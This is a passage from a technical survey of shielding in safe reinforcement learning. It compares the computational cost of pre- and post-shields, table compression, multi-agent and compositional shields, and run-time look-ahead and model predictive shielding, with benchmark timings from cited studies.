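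A post-shield checks only the action the agent has chosen. This takes one lookup and one comparison, however many actions there are. Before the agent chooses, a pre-shield gives it a mask with one bit for each of the |A| actions. Producing and applying the mask takes time proportional to |A|, but the drone's mask has only four bits. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept a mask, whereas a post-shield works with any algorithm.

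Pre-shields and post-shields come from the same solution of the safety game, so synthesizing either takes the same amount of computation (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026, *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*). Heck and colleagues show that any post-shield can be turned into a pre-shield by listing the actions it would leave unchanged, which takes |A| checks. These checks add little time when each is a lookup, but they can add a lot when the agent has to calculate each answer at run time.

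When a post-shield rejects an action, it has to supply another. The simplest replacement requires no search: a fixed action engineers know to be safe, such as braking. Pranger and Könighofer also suggest the permitted action with the lowest risk or the one the agent values most. Finding either takes up to |A| comparisons. If the agent ranks its actions, the shield can go down the list until it finds a permitted one. None of these options requires the agent to run its policy again.

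Under a probabilistic shield, the agent can by chance reach a state where every action's risk exceeds the threshold. TempestPy's pre-shield then permits only the actions with the lowest risk, which it can find from the stored values. Under a zero-risk shield, the agent can't reach such a state if the model is correct and the agent starts in the winning region.

### Why synthesis becomes expensive

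Shield synthesis has to consider every state, and each variable added to the model multiplies the number of states. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running synthesis on a laptop for a simulated car that had to keep a safe distance from other vehicles.

| Highway model | Entries in the shield's table |
|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 |
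| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 |

Letting the speed vary between 20 and 29 metres per second made the two-lane table about ten times as large. The largest model's table had about 650 times as many entries as the smallest's and took 500 times as long to compute, 50 seconds compared with 0.1. When Rieder and colleagues computed shields for slippery grids, the time also grew in proportion to the number of cells. A 5 × 5 grid took 0.15 seconds on average, and a 50 × 50 grid, with 100 times as many cells, took 15.4 seconds.

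These results match the linear bound, but adding a few variables, vehicles or rules can still multiply a model's size until it is too large to handle. At one byte per entry, even the largest highway table needs only about 232 kilobytes, so the shield is easy to store. The model used to compute it can be a bigger problem. TempestPy lists every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic methods, which use formulas to describe large sets of states without listing them.

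### Leaving variables out and compressing the table

Engineers can shrink a model by leaving out variables that don't affect safety. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users do this for systems with continuous states. In the paper's main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. The shield can ignore the model's count of hits, which matters only for learning to play efficiently, and its clock, which is always at zero when the player has to decide. Leaving out a variable that does affect safety can make the shield unsafe.

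The ball's position and velocity do matter, and both are continuous, so the tool divides velocity into 1,300 intervals and position into 550. It also records whether the ball has stopped, which gives 1,300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells. It then solves a safety game on these cells. A coarser grid would need less computation, but an action counts as safe in a cell only if it is safe from every point in that cell. With larger cells, the shield therefore blocks more actions and may find no safe action at all.

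Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions. Once the table is complete, a second algorithm merges such cells into rectangular regions, which the tool can store as a decision tree. The resulting shield is smaller but permits the same actions as the original.

| System | Cells | Synthesis time | Regions after merging | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
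| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

Compression made the bouncing ball's shield about 480 times smaller, which helps it fit on a small embedded computer. Each lookup now requires several comparisons down the decision tree instead of one table access. If the tree is well balanced, 2,972 regions need about 12 comparisons. Rieder and colleagues also used decision trees, mainly to make shields easier to understand, and reduced their largest highway table to a tree with 555 nodes.

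Compression saves memory but not synthesis time, because the tool must first compute the full table. Synthesis time also depends on more than the number of cells. The voltage converter had less than a tenth as many cells as the bouncing ball but took more than six times as long. The tool runs simulations to work out where each action can lead, and because the converter's behaviour varies randomly, the tool ran 20 simulations from each sampled state instead of one.

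A better choice of variables can reduce both synthesis time and memory. Brorholt and colleagues replaced the ball's position with its mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. The new grid had 25 × 26 × 2 = 1,300 cells. Synthesis took 5 seconds instead of 218, and merging reduced the result to 79 regions.

The simulations can miss rare outcomes, so these shields aren't proven safe. None of 10,000 test runs with the bouncing ball was unsafe, which puts the probability of an unsafe run below 0.00053 with 99% confidence.

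### Limits on speed and acceleration

Some rules concern how a system moves as well as where it is. For example, a car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked, but about to crash if it is moving fast towards the wall. If the model records only positions, a shield must compute speed from two consecutive positions, acceleration from three, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from four. In general, a limit on the m-th derivative of position depends on m + 1 consecutive positions.

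The simplest approach is to treat each sequence of m + 1 positions as one state in a larger safety game. Cano and colleagues show that remembering m positions is enough, because the move being considered supplies the last one, and that some problems can't be solved with fewer. Synthesis then takes time proportional to |S|^(m+1) |A|. For a drone with 36 cells and four moves, this is 5,184 steps for a speed limit, 186,624 for an acceleration limit and 6.7 million for a jerk limit.

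Most of these sequences are physically impossible because the drone can't jump across the map. If the drone can reach at most B cells in one move, the time is proportional to |S| B^m |A|. With B = 5, a jerk limit takes 18,000 computation steps. Cano and colleagues save more time by solving the limits in order. If a sequence already breaks the speed limit, or makes breaking it unavoidable, the program doesn't need to check its acceleration.

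The three methods were tested on a MacBook with a simulated car on a grid and a 60-second limit on each computation.

| Test | m + 1 positions | m positions | One limit at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 grid, limits on five derivatives | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s |
| 470 × 120 grid, limits on four derivatives | Over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s |
| 540 × 120 grid, same limits | Over 60 s | Over 60 s | 24.3 s |
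| 540 × 120 grid, faster car and looser limits | Over 60 s | Over 60 s | Over 60 s |

In the first test, solving one limit at a time also reduced memory use from 4.7 gigabytes to 132 megabytes. The benefit depends on how many sequences the earlier limits rule out before the program reaches the later ones, which was about 90% in the second and third tests and none in the fourth. Tighter limits can therefore make a shield quicker to compute by leaving fewer sequences to check.

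### Rebuilding a shield from a learned model

Engineers often don't know the exact probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they know which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. While the agent learns its task, the program counts which states follow each action. By default, it uses these counts every 1,000 episodes to re-estimate the probabilities and compute a new shield, with a look-ahead of 100 steps and a risk threshold of 5%. Each estimate is a range that narrows as data accumulates, and the program computes the shield for the worst case within these ranges.

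The updates take more computation than any other part of the method, but that computation is spread over many decisions. With 2,000 states, four actions and a look-ahead of 100, one update takes about 800,000 small calculations. If there are 1,000 episodes of 100 steps between updates, that averages eight calculations per decision.

The agent can violate the constraint during training, because the first shields rely on very little data and the agent chooses one action in 20 at random without consulting the shield. Without these random choices, a cautious early shield could permanently block safe actions that the agent had never tried.

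Brorholt and colleagues tested rebuilding intervals from 250 to 2,000 episodes in five simulated environments, the largest with 2,000 states. More frequent rebuilding didn't always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 12.9% of episodes were unsafe with an interval of 250, compared with 7.0% with an interval of 2,000. In a task where the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, 0% were unsafe with an interval of 250 and 8.2% with an interval of 2,000, but the agent trained with the shorter interval also earned much less reward.

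They also varied the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps. In one environment, the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the more rewarding road carried a risk of harm. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, while no episodes were unsafe with 100 steps or more. In the aircraft task, where episodes last only 20 steps, every look-ahead from 25 to 200 gave the same results. Computation grows in proportion to the look-ahead, so using 200 steps in that task would take about eight times as much computation as using 25, with no benefit.

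## Several constraints and several agents at once

Real systems usually have several rules, some of which depend on the order of events, and often several agents that can interfere with each other. Each extra rule or agent multiplies the number of situations that shield synthesis has to cover. Engineers can split the problem into smaller ones, but the resulting shields are safe to use together only under certain conditions.

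### Turning a rule into a monitor

Suppose the drone must not enter a hospital's airspace in cell 4C until it has visited a control tower in 1C. Its position alone doesn't show whether it may enter 4C, so the shield also needs a record of the tower visit. A three-state automaton can keep this record. It starts in "not cleared" and moves to "cleared" when the drone reaches 1C. If the drone enters 4C before that, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there.

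*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) expresses such rules in a fragment of linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". A program compiles each rule into a monitor automaton. This works for any rule whose violation shows up after finitely many steps, such as Könighofer and colleagues' example of answering every request within five time units. By contrast, no finite flight can violate a rule that the drone must eventually reach its destination, because the drone could still arrive later.

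To compute a shield, the program pairs each state of the environment with each state of the monitor and treats every pair containing "violated" as unsafe. With 36 cells and three monitor states, there are 108 pairs. The program can then solve the usual safety game on these pairs.

Ten three-state monitors are easy to run because they have only 30 states in all and need ten small updates per decision. But synthesis has to consider combinations of their states, and there can be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of these per cell, or about 2.1 million over 36 cells. If each monitor has one "violated" state, the program can merge all the combinations that contain a violation, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 others per cell. Each further monitor still doubles that number, much as each extra budget multiplied the size of the planning tables.

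### When two rules conflict

Engineers could avoid the product by computing a separate shield for each rule and permitting only the actions that every shield permits. For ten rules, this takes ten lookups per decision. However, the agent may reach a state where the shields together block every action.

Suppose 3C, just west of the hospital, is a one-way lane that the drone must leave to the east. If the drone enters 3C before visiting the tower, the rules permit these moves:

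| Rule | Permitted moves from 3C |
|---|---|
| Visit the tower before entering 4C | North, south, west |
| Leave 3C to the east | East |
| Both rules | None |

Neither shield keeps the drone out of 3C, because from there the drone can still obey each rule separately. But while the monitor is in "not cleared", every move from 3C breaks a rule, so the algorithm solving the safety game on the product marks that combination as dangerous in its first round. The resulting shield blocks moves into 3C until the drone has visited the tower.

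*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) defines two shields as compatible if, in every state, there is at least one action that both permit. Compatible shields are safe to combine because any action both permit keeps the agent inside both winning regions, where there is again an action both permit. Checking compatibility takes one pass over the combined states, but there may be too many states even for one pass. The check is unnecessary when, for example, one rule limits where a drone flies, another limits when it transmits, and the drone can choose the two independently.

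If the shields are incompatible, the program has to solve the joint game, but it can start from the states that lie in the winning region of every separate game. Continuous controllers can run into the same conflict when no action satisfies all of their barrier constraints.

Splitting a problem also takes computation. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes a method that divides a map into regions and computes a shield for each. If the agent can't tell which of two regions it is in, it may take only the actions that both shields permit. On one obstacle-avoidance task, synthesis took 1 second for the whole 37-state model and 2 seconds for the 26-state split version.

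### Joint actions

When several agents move at once, whether a move is safe can depend on what the others do. A shield may then have to check joint actions, which specify one action for every agent. Six drones that can each move in four directions or hover have 5⁶ = 15,625 joint actions. If each drone can be in any of 36 positions, there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, joint positions. A table with one bit for each joint action in each joint position would take about 4 terabytes.

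A pre-shield based on this table would need a mask with 15,625 entries at every step. If each drone has its own mask, the six masks have only 30 entries in total. The drones can then choose independently, but only if every combination of allowed moves is safe.

Researchers have built shields for several agents in four main ways:

| Shield | What synthesis covers | What it needs while agents act | Safe behaviour it may block |
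|---|---|---|---|
| Central | All agents together | Every agent's proposed action, collected in one place | None, if the model is exact |
| Factored | One region of the map at a time | Communication within regions and across borders | Some moves between regions |
| Decentralised | All agents together, then a split into individual shields | Enough shared information for each agent to find its own mask | Moves that are safe only if agents coordinate |
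| Compositional | One agent at a time | Each agent's own observations | Moves that break the promises agents make to each other |

### Central and factored shields

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced the central and factored shields for agents that are still learning. The central shield comes from a safety game that treats all the agents as one player. If a joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes the actions of as few agents as possible. For example, if one agent stays still and its neighbour tries to move into the same cell, the shield makes the neighbour stay still too.

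On four grid maps, the central shield prevented all collisions between two agents, but synthesis failed with more than two. The factored version divides each map into blocks of 3 × 3 cells and computes a shield for each block. Because each shield covers only a limited number of agents, the size of its safety game doesn't depend on the number of agents elsewhere. An agent can cross a border only if one shield allows it to leave and the other allows it to join. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

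In two further tests, with four agents and 5 × 5 blocks, the agents with shields had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, they had about 207 in one test and 14,419 in the other.

Border requests can delay agents. On one map, two agents took an average of 14.0 steps to reach their targets with factored shields and 12.0 with a central one. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can get stuck at borders because neighbouring shields don't share information. Their method merges the shields of nearby agents. But Brorholt and colleagues point out that these shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee safety beyond that.

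### Splitting a central shield between agents

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removed the need for communication. Its algorithm takes a finished central shield and gives each agent its own mask. For each state, it starts with one safe joint action, then adds an action to an agent's mask only if every new combination with actions in the other agents' masks is safe. Each agent must also be able to work out the shield's next state from what it observes, without knowing what the others did.

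Using a separate mask for each agent instead of a central shield rules out some safe joint actions. An example by Adalat and colleagues is equivalent to two drones on opposite sides of an empty cell, each of which can wait or enter. Every joint action is safe except both entering, so a central shield permits three of the four. Separate masks can permit at most two, by letting one drone wait or enter and making the other wait. If six drones surround the cell, seven joint actions are safe, but separate masks still permit at most two.

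Such contested states are uncommon on an open grid. In tests with two agents, which have 25 joint actions, the central shield permitted an average of 23.30 per state and the decentralised one 22.07. Splitting the central shield took under 30 seconds, and the time grows linearly with the shield's size. Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and it had 71,130 states before duplicate and unreachable ones were removed. Its size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents, so splitting it afterwards doesn't reduce the hardest part of the computation, which is building the central shield.

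Splitting a shield between agents is harder when they observe different things. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) describes two agents that must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. The shield works if the algorithm fixes agent 2's action and lets agent 1 adapt to the state. If it fixes agent 1's action instead, agent 2 has no action that is safe in both states.

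The number of ways to make such choices grows exponentially with the number of states. With two options in each of 36 states, there are about 69 billion combinations. The 2024 method therefore encodes the choice as a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The general problem is undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case), so the method sometimes reports failure even though a shield exists.

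When engineers have no model, agents can learn their masks from experience, as Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) show in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network scores each agent's actions separately, so six agents with five actions each need 30 scores instead of one for each of the 15,625 joint actions. These masks greatly reduce violations but don't guarantee safety, so they can't enforce a hard constraint.

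### Letting agents rely on each other

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield. In their main example, a line of cars must keep every gap between 0 and 200 metres. The front car drives unpredictably, and each car behind it observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. A car in the middle can't guarantee its own safety, because the car behind might hit it. Both cars would then stop, and the gap to the car ahead could grow past the limit.

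The solution is for each car to assume that the car behind will never hit it, which is justified because the car behind has a shield that prevents this. The program starts with the last car, which doesn't need the assumption, and works forwards. It can then compute each shield from three variables instead of the state of the whole line.

Shields computed in this way are safe together under three conditions:

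- Agents rely on each other in a fixed order, with no circles.
- A shield treats an observation as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. A drone that sees only its own position, for example, must treat a shared cell as unsafe, because another drone might be there.
- The shields always leave at least one joint action. This holds automatically if each shield limits only its own agent's actions and the environment allows every combination of them.

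Some tasks need promises in both directions. In one test by Adalat and colleagues, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, its shield must keep it away from the doors, since a holder might step off its plate. If each holder promises to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, the shield can let the runner through.

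Their method allows circular promises because it checks all of them together. It combines the environment with a monitor for each promise, solves one game on the product, and then gives each agent its own mask. In three of the six test tasks, no set of ordinary individual shields could enforce the chosen rule, but the method found promises that could. However, it has to work over the joint state space again, and it may have to solve a new game for each set of promises it tries.

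### Measured synthesis times and failures

| Study | Shield | Agents | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Central | 2 | Under 2 minutes |
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Central | More than 2 | Failed |
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Factored | 4 | Under 2 minutes |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Central, gaps up to 200 m | 2 | Under 3% complete after 12 hours |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Central, gaps up to 50 m | 2 | 78 minutes |
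| Brorholt and colleagues | Compositional, gaps up to 50 m | 2 | 3 seconds |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Compositional, gaps up to 200 m | 9 | 6.5 seconds |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Compositional, chemical plant | 10 | Under 1 second |

The studies used different problems and computers, so only times from the same study are comparable. The chemical plant has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint actions, yet its shields took less time to compute than those for two cars, partly because its ten production units need only two kinds of shield. Similarly, all nine controlled cars use copies of one shield. If every agent were different, the program would have to compute a shield for each, and the total time would grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

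The compositional times also leave out the work of choosing the promises, which Brorholt and colleagues did by hand and call "an art". Adalat and colleagues automated this step, but only for teams of two or three agents. For a line of three cars, two of them controlled, their program certified 22 of 12,001 sets of promises as safe. Training took 0.73 hours with these promises and 0.77 hours with ordinary shields, but neither figure includes the search.

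When agents see only part of the map, a successfully synthesised shield can still be of little use. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each agent a shield that tracks which states the global shield might be in. If the global shield has n states, a local one can need up to 2ⁿ, one for each set of possible states. The table shows results for three agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, where each agent chose at random among its permitted actions.

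| Shield | Agents see | Collision | No action guaranteed safe | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 cell away | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 cell away | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Cautious | 2 cells away | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Permissive | 2 cells away | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield often made agents stay where they were. The permissive shield let them move, but when they had a view of only one cell, it often had no actions left that it could guarantee were safe. Seeing one cell further let the agents rule out more of the possible states, which removed most of these failures.

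## Checking actions by looking ahead at run time

A shield computed in advance covers every state in the model, including many that the agent will never visit. An agent can instead check its options from its current state shortly before it acts. This avoids most of the shield synthesis and works on a map that has just changed, but every decision takes longer. The extra time depends mainly on how far ahead the agent checks.

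### Analysing only the states within reach

Some tables are too large to compute in advance. If an agent's cameras can only narrow the current state to a set of possible states, its shield needs a table entry for every such set. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests computing these entries at run time, only for the sets the agent encounters.

The simplest way to look ahead is to follow every possible future. If the drone has four moves and the wind gives each move two possible outcomes, there are 8 branches after one step and 8^h after h steps. The number of branches is 32,768 at h = 5 and about 10¹⁸ at h = 20.

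Many of these branches lead to the same cells, because the town has only 36. A program can merge them by analysing each cell once for each number of remaining steps. It examines 8 outcomes at the first step, at most 64 at the second, and at most 36 × 8 = 288 at each later step. The total is at most 936 for five steps and 5,256 for 20. This is the same h-step dynamic program that computes shields in advance, restricted to the cells the drone can reach.

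Merging helps less when several things move at once. On an open grid without wind, one drone can be in (h + 1)² different cells after h moves, and each additional drone multiplies the number of combinations by the same factor.

### Using the time between decisions

Many agents only occasionally have a real choice to make. A service robot, for example, picks a direction at the end of a corridor and then spends several seconds in the next corridor. Online shielding analyses the next choice during that time.

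When the robot enters a corridor, the program builds a small MDP covering the trip to the next junction and the h steps after it. Other agents will have moved by then, so the MDP includes every position they might reach, with probabilities from a model of their behaviour. For each direction at the junction, the program calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision within those h steps. The shield blocks directions that are much riskier than the safest one, which always stays available. If another agent turns a corner in the meantime, the program can update the result and reuse most of its calculations.

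The method's developers tested it on a two-player version of Snake, where each snake chooses a corridor at every crossing. They timed 200 shield computations on an ordinary laptop processor, with look-aheads of 10 to 29 steps.

| Look-ahead | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |
| 20 steps | Under 1 s | About 3 s |
| Close to 30 steps | Over 10 s | Minutes |

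The time grew exponentially with the look-ahead. The number of possible game positions also grows exponentially with the length of the snakes, but lengthening them from 10 to 15 had only a slight effect on the time because most of those positions are out of reach. In a similar game, computing a shield in advance took about six hours for a look-ahead of only 10 steps. The developers estimate that a look-ahead close to 30 would take days.

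An online check isn't guaranteed to finish on time. If the robot reaches the junction before the check finishes, it has to wait, which a fixed-wing aircraft, for example, can't do. An agent that makes a new choice at every step also has no spare time for the check.

*RECREG* (2026) measures the effect of running a model check at every step. One version calculates exact probabilities and another estimates them from 10,000 samples. The published speeds, converted from frames per second, give these times per step:

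| Environment | No model check | Exact check | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.4 ms | 0.8 ms | 11 ms |
| Bridge crossing | 0.5 ms | 1.0 ms | 13 ms |
| 15 × 15 grid | 0.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 17 ms |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.4 ms | 4.0 ms | 37 ms |

In Mini Pac-Man, the exact check made each step about ten times as long, and sampling made it almost 100 times as long. If an agent took 100 milliseconds to choose an action, the exact check would take up less than 4% of each step's time.

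An agent trained with a shield still needs one after training. In experiments on online shielding, Snake agents trained with a shield caused more collisions once it was switched off than agents trained without one. The shield had blocked the actions that would have taught them what to avoid, and penalising them for each blocked action didn't fully solve the problem. The checks therefore keep taking time for as long as the agent operates.

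### What a short look-ahead misses

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of bounded look-ahead on Atari 2600 games. They wrote safety rules, such as not letting a gun overheat, for about 30 games and used the game emulator as an exact model. At each step, their shield allows an action only if some sequence of later actions keeps to the rule for the next h steps.

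With 18 possible actions, there are 5,832 sequences of three actions and about 1.9 million sequences of five. The shield rarely has to try them all, because it first simulates what the agent would do anyway and tries other sequences only if that breaks the rule. While the agent's own plan stays safe, a five-step check needs only five simulated steps. The shield also keeps a record of unsafe sequences from one step to the next.

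A look-ahead of five was enough for rules that an agent breaks by its most recent actions. In the game Assault, for example, the gun overheats only if the player fires when it is almost too hot, so the agent can prevent this by not firing at that point. With the shield, both agents that Giacobbe and colleagues tested obeyed all such rules without further training.

Most of the other rules required looking further ahead. Of the 43 rules in the full study, one agent broke 26 in every run, with or without the shield, and the other broke 21. One rule for the game Bowling forbids missing all the pins, but the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames earlier. Looking even 100 steps ahead would mean checking up to 10¹²⁵ action sequences. When the shield finds no safe sequence, it lets the agent continue as before, so it can't enforce a hard constraint.

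The same failure can happen with a physical system. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall 8 metres away and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so a crash is already inevitable. But it travels only 7.5 metres in the first second of braking, so a check that looks one second ahead finds no collision and wrongly classifies the drone's state as safe.

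In tests on small grids, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that longer look-aheads generally led to better routes but increased the computation per step. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) avoids some of the extra simulation by training neural networks to estimate the harm that might occur after the look-ahead ends. The check can then account for more distant dangers, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

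### Simulating a backup policy

A finite look-ahead can guarantee safety indefinitely if it has to end somewhere the agent can remain safe. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, uses a backup policy for this, a simple controller that engineers know to be safe from certain states. Before each action, the program does the following:

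1. It simulates the action that the agent has proposed.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to h steps.
3. If the backup policy reaches one of its known safe states without passing through an unsafe one, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the agent follows the backup policy for this step and proposes a new action at the next.

The drone's backup policy could be to brake and then hover. At 10 metres per second, the drone needs 10 metres to stop. If the proposed action would leave it 12 metres from the wall at that speed, the program accepts the action. If the action would leave it only 8 metres away at the same speed, the simulated drone hits the wall and the program rejects the action.

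The method requires a known, deterministic model, in which each action has one outcome. The backup policy also chooses only one action in each state, so the simulation never branches. With h = 100, checking a proposed action takes at most 101 simulated steps, and checking all four of the drone's moves takes at most 404. Bastani points out that the program can set a time limit. If the simulation hasn't finished by then, the agent uses the backup policy, which is still safe.

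The guarantee holds after every decision because the agent always has a backup policy that works from its current state. The backup policy works from the starting state. If the program accepts an action, the simulation has shown that the backup policy will also work from the next state. If the program rejects the action, the agent follows the backup policy, which is already known to work from the current state.

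A look-ahead that is too short now makes the agent more cautious instead of less safe. If each simulated step lasts a tenth of a second, braking from 10 metres per second takes 20 steps, so a check with h = 10 would reject the action even if the wall were a kilometre away. The drone could fly no faster than 5 metres per second, the highest speed from which it can stop in 10 steps.

Engineers have to prove in advance that the backup policy keeps the agent safe forever from some set of states that includes every starting state. They don't have to prove anything about how the agent gets back to that set, because the simulation checks this each time. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) explains that, for a robot with brakes, a state is recoverable if the robot can brake safely to a stop. When braking isn't enough, Bastani trains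 a recovery policy by reinforcement learning and combines it with a simple controller that keeps the system steady once it has recovered.

He tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move while balancing a pole. The shield simulated up to 100 steps of recovery. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps. When he extended the runs to 1,000 steps, it was almost never safe on its own but always safe with the shield. A version without the recovery policy was also safe, but the cart barely moved because it could never leave the set of states that he had proved safe in advance.

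The check is quick because it tests only whether one particular fallback works, whereas a tree search looks for any sequence of actions that would work. Model predictive shielding therefore rejects some safe actions. For example, it rejects flying towards an obstacle when the drone would be unable to stop in time but could still steer around it.

### Planning the recovery

An agent that brakes whenever its plan looks unsafe can get stuck in front of an obstacle, proposing the same move and braking again each time. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues add a planner that searches for a more useful way to recover (*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

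The first check is the same as before. If it rejects the proposed action, the planner searches for the five-action sequence that earns the most reward, including an estimate of what the agent could earn afterwards. The original backup policy must still work from every state along the way. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process from the new state.

The planner searches a tree of possible action sequences. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions, and each extra step multiplies the number by 10. The planner explores only the most promising ones. It expands 100 nodes with 10 actions each, so it examines about 1,000 states and must simulate the backup policy from each. Planning took 0.4 seconds on average each time the shield intervened, using unoptimised Python code on one processor core. When Banerjee and colleagues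 varied the plan length from two to nine actions, the number of expansions needed to explore the deepest level grew roughly exponentially.

The exponential growth affects how much reward the agent earns during recovery, but not whether it is safe. If the planner finds no plan within its budget, the agent uses the original backup policy. Engineers can therefore set the planning time in advance and accept worse plans when that time is short.

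In eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the trained agents needed 76% fewer interventions than with ordinary model predictive shielding, because they had learned from the planner's recoveries. The table shows four of these tasks. The last column is the number of interventions multiplied by 0.4 seconds.

| Task | Interventions per run, ordinary | Interventions per run, dynamic | Planning time per run, dynamic |
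|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, robot that accelerates in any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | About 4 s |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled robot | 144.9 | 105.2 | About 42 s |
| Two rotating gates with thick walls, robot that accelerates in any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | About 10 s |
| Two rotating gates with thick walls, two-wheeled robot | 106.2 | 18.4 | About 7 s |

The ordinary method needs no planning time, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less computation. The average delay can also be short even when some delays are too long. A robot that must act ten times a second can't pause for 0.4 seconds next to a moving wall.

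On one of the tasks with thick-walled gates, plans of five actions worked much better than plans of one. Plans of nine helped the agent learn faster than plans of five, but it performed no better after training.

### Checking recovery with a learned model

Both forms of model predictive shielding assume that engineers know exactly how the system behaves. If its behaviour is uncertain, the same action can lead to many different states, so simulating a single future is not enough. The usual solution is to simulate many random futures and count how often the backup policy fails.

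Strict risk limits require many samples. To be 99% confident that the risk is below 0.001, the program needs about 4,600 simulated futures without a failure. For a risk below 0.0001, it needs about 46,000. It also has to test whether each simulated state is safe. If it simulates K futures and allows N steps for recovery in each (the recovery horizon), it runs N × K tests. With N = 100 and K = 46,000, that is 4.6 million tests for one decision.

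Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, replace the samples with a direct calculation. They learn the system's behaviour with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. From the current state, the program calculates the average and spread of the predicted state at each later step, which together define an ellipsoid of likely states. It accepts the proposed action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last one lies within the set where the backup policy is known to work.

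The time for this check grows roughly in proportion to N and does not depend on K. A stricter limit requires larger ellipsoids but no extra calculation steps. Reducing the permitted risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 widens the ellipsoids from about 3.1 to 3.7 standard deviations in each direction.

Goodall and Belardinelli timed both approaches on the cart and pole, using a model built from 1,000 observations.

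| Recovery horizon N | Direct calculation | 5 samples | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 s | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 6.9 s |
| 20 | 1.7 s | 1.9 s | 3.2 s | 35.6 s |
| 40 | 2.8 s | 3.6 s | 6.2 s | 47.0 s |
| 100 | 6.5 s | 8.9 s | 15.2 s | 115.8 s |

Sampling was faster only for short horizons with few samples, too few to support a strict limit. The experiments didn't include 46,000 samples because that would have taken too long. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of samples, a 100-step check with that many would take about 18 minutes. With a larger model built from 5,000 observations, the direct calculation took 10.4 seconds for 100 steps, while even five samples took 265 seconds. All these times are too long for balancing a real pole, which requires several corrections a second.

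If a run has ten times as many steps, engineers have to allow a tenth as much risk per decision to keep the total risk the same. A sampled check then needs ten times as many samples per decision, whereas the direct calculation only needs wider ellipsoids, about 4.3 standard deviations for a risk of 0.00001.

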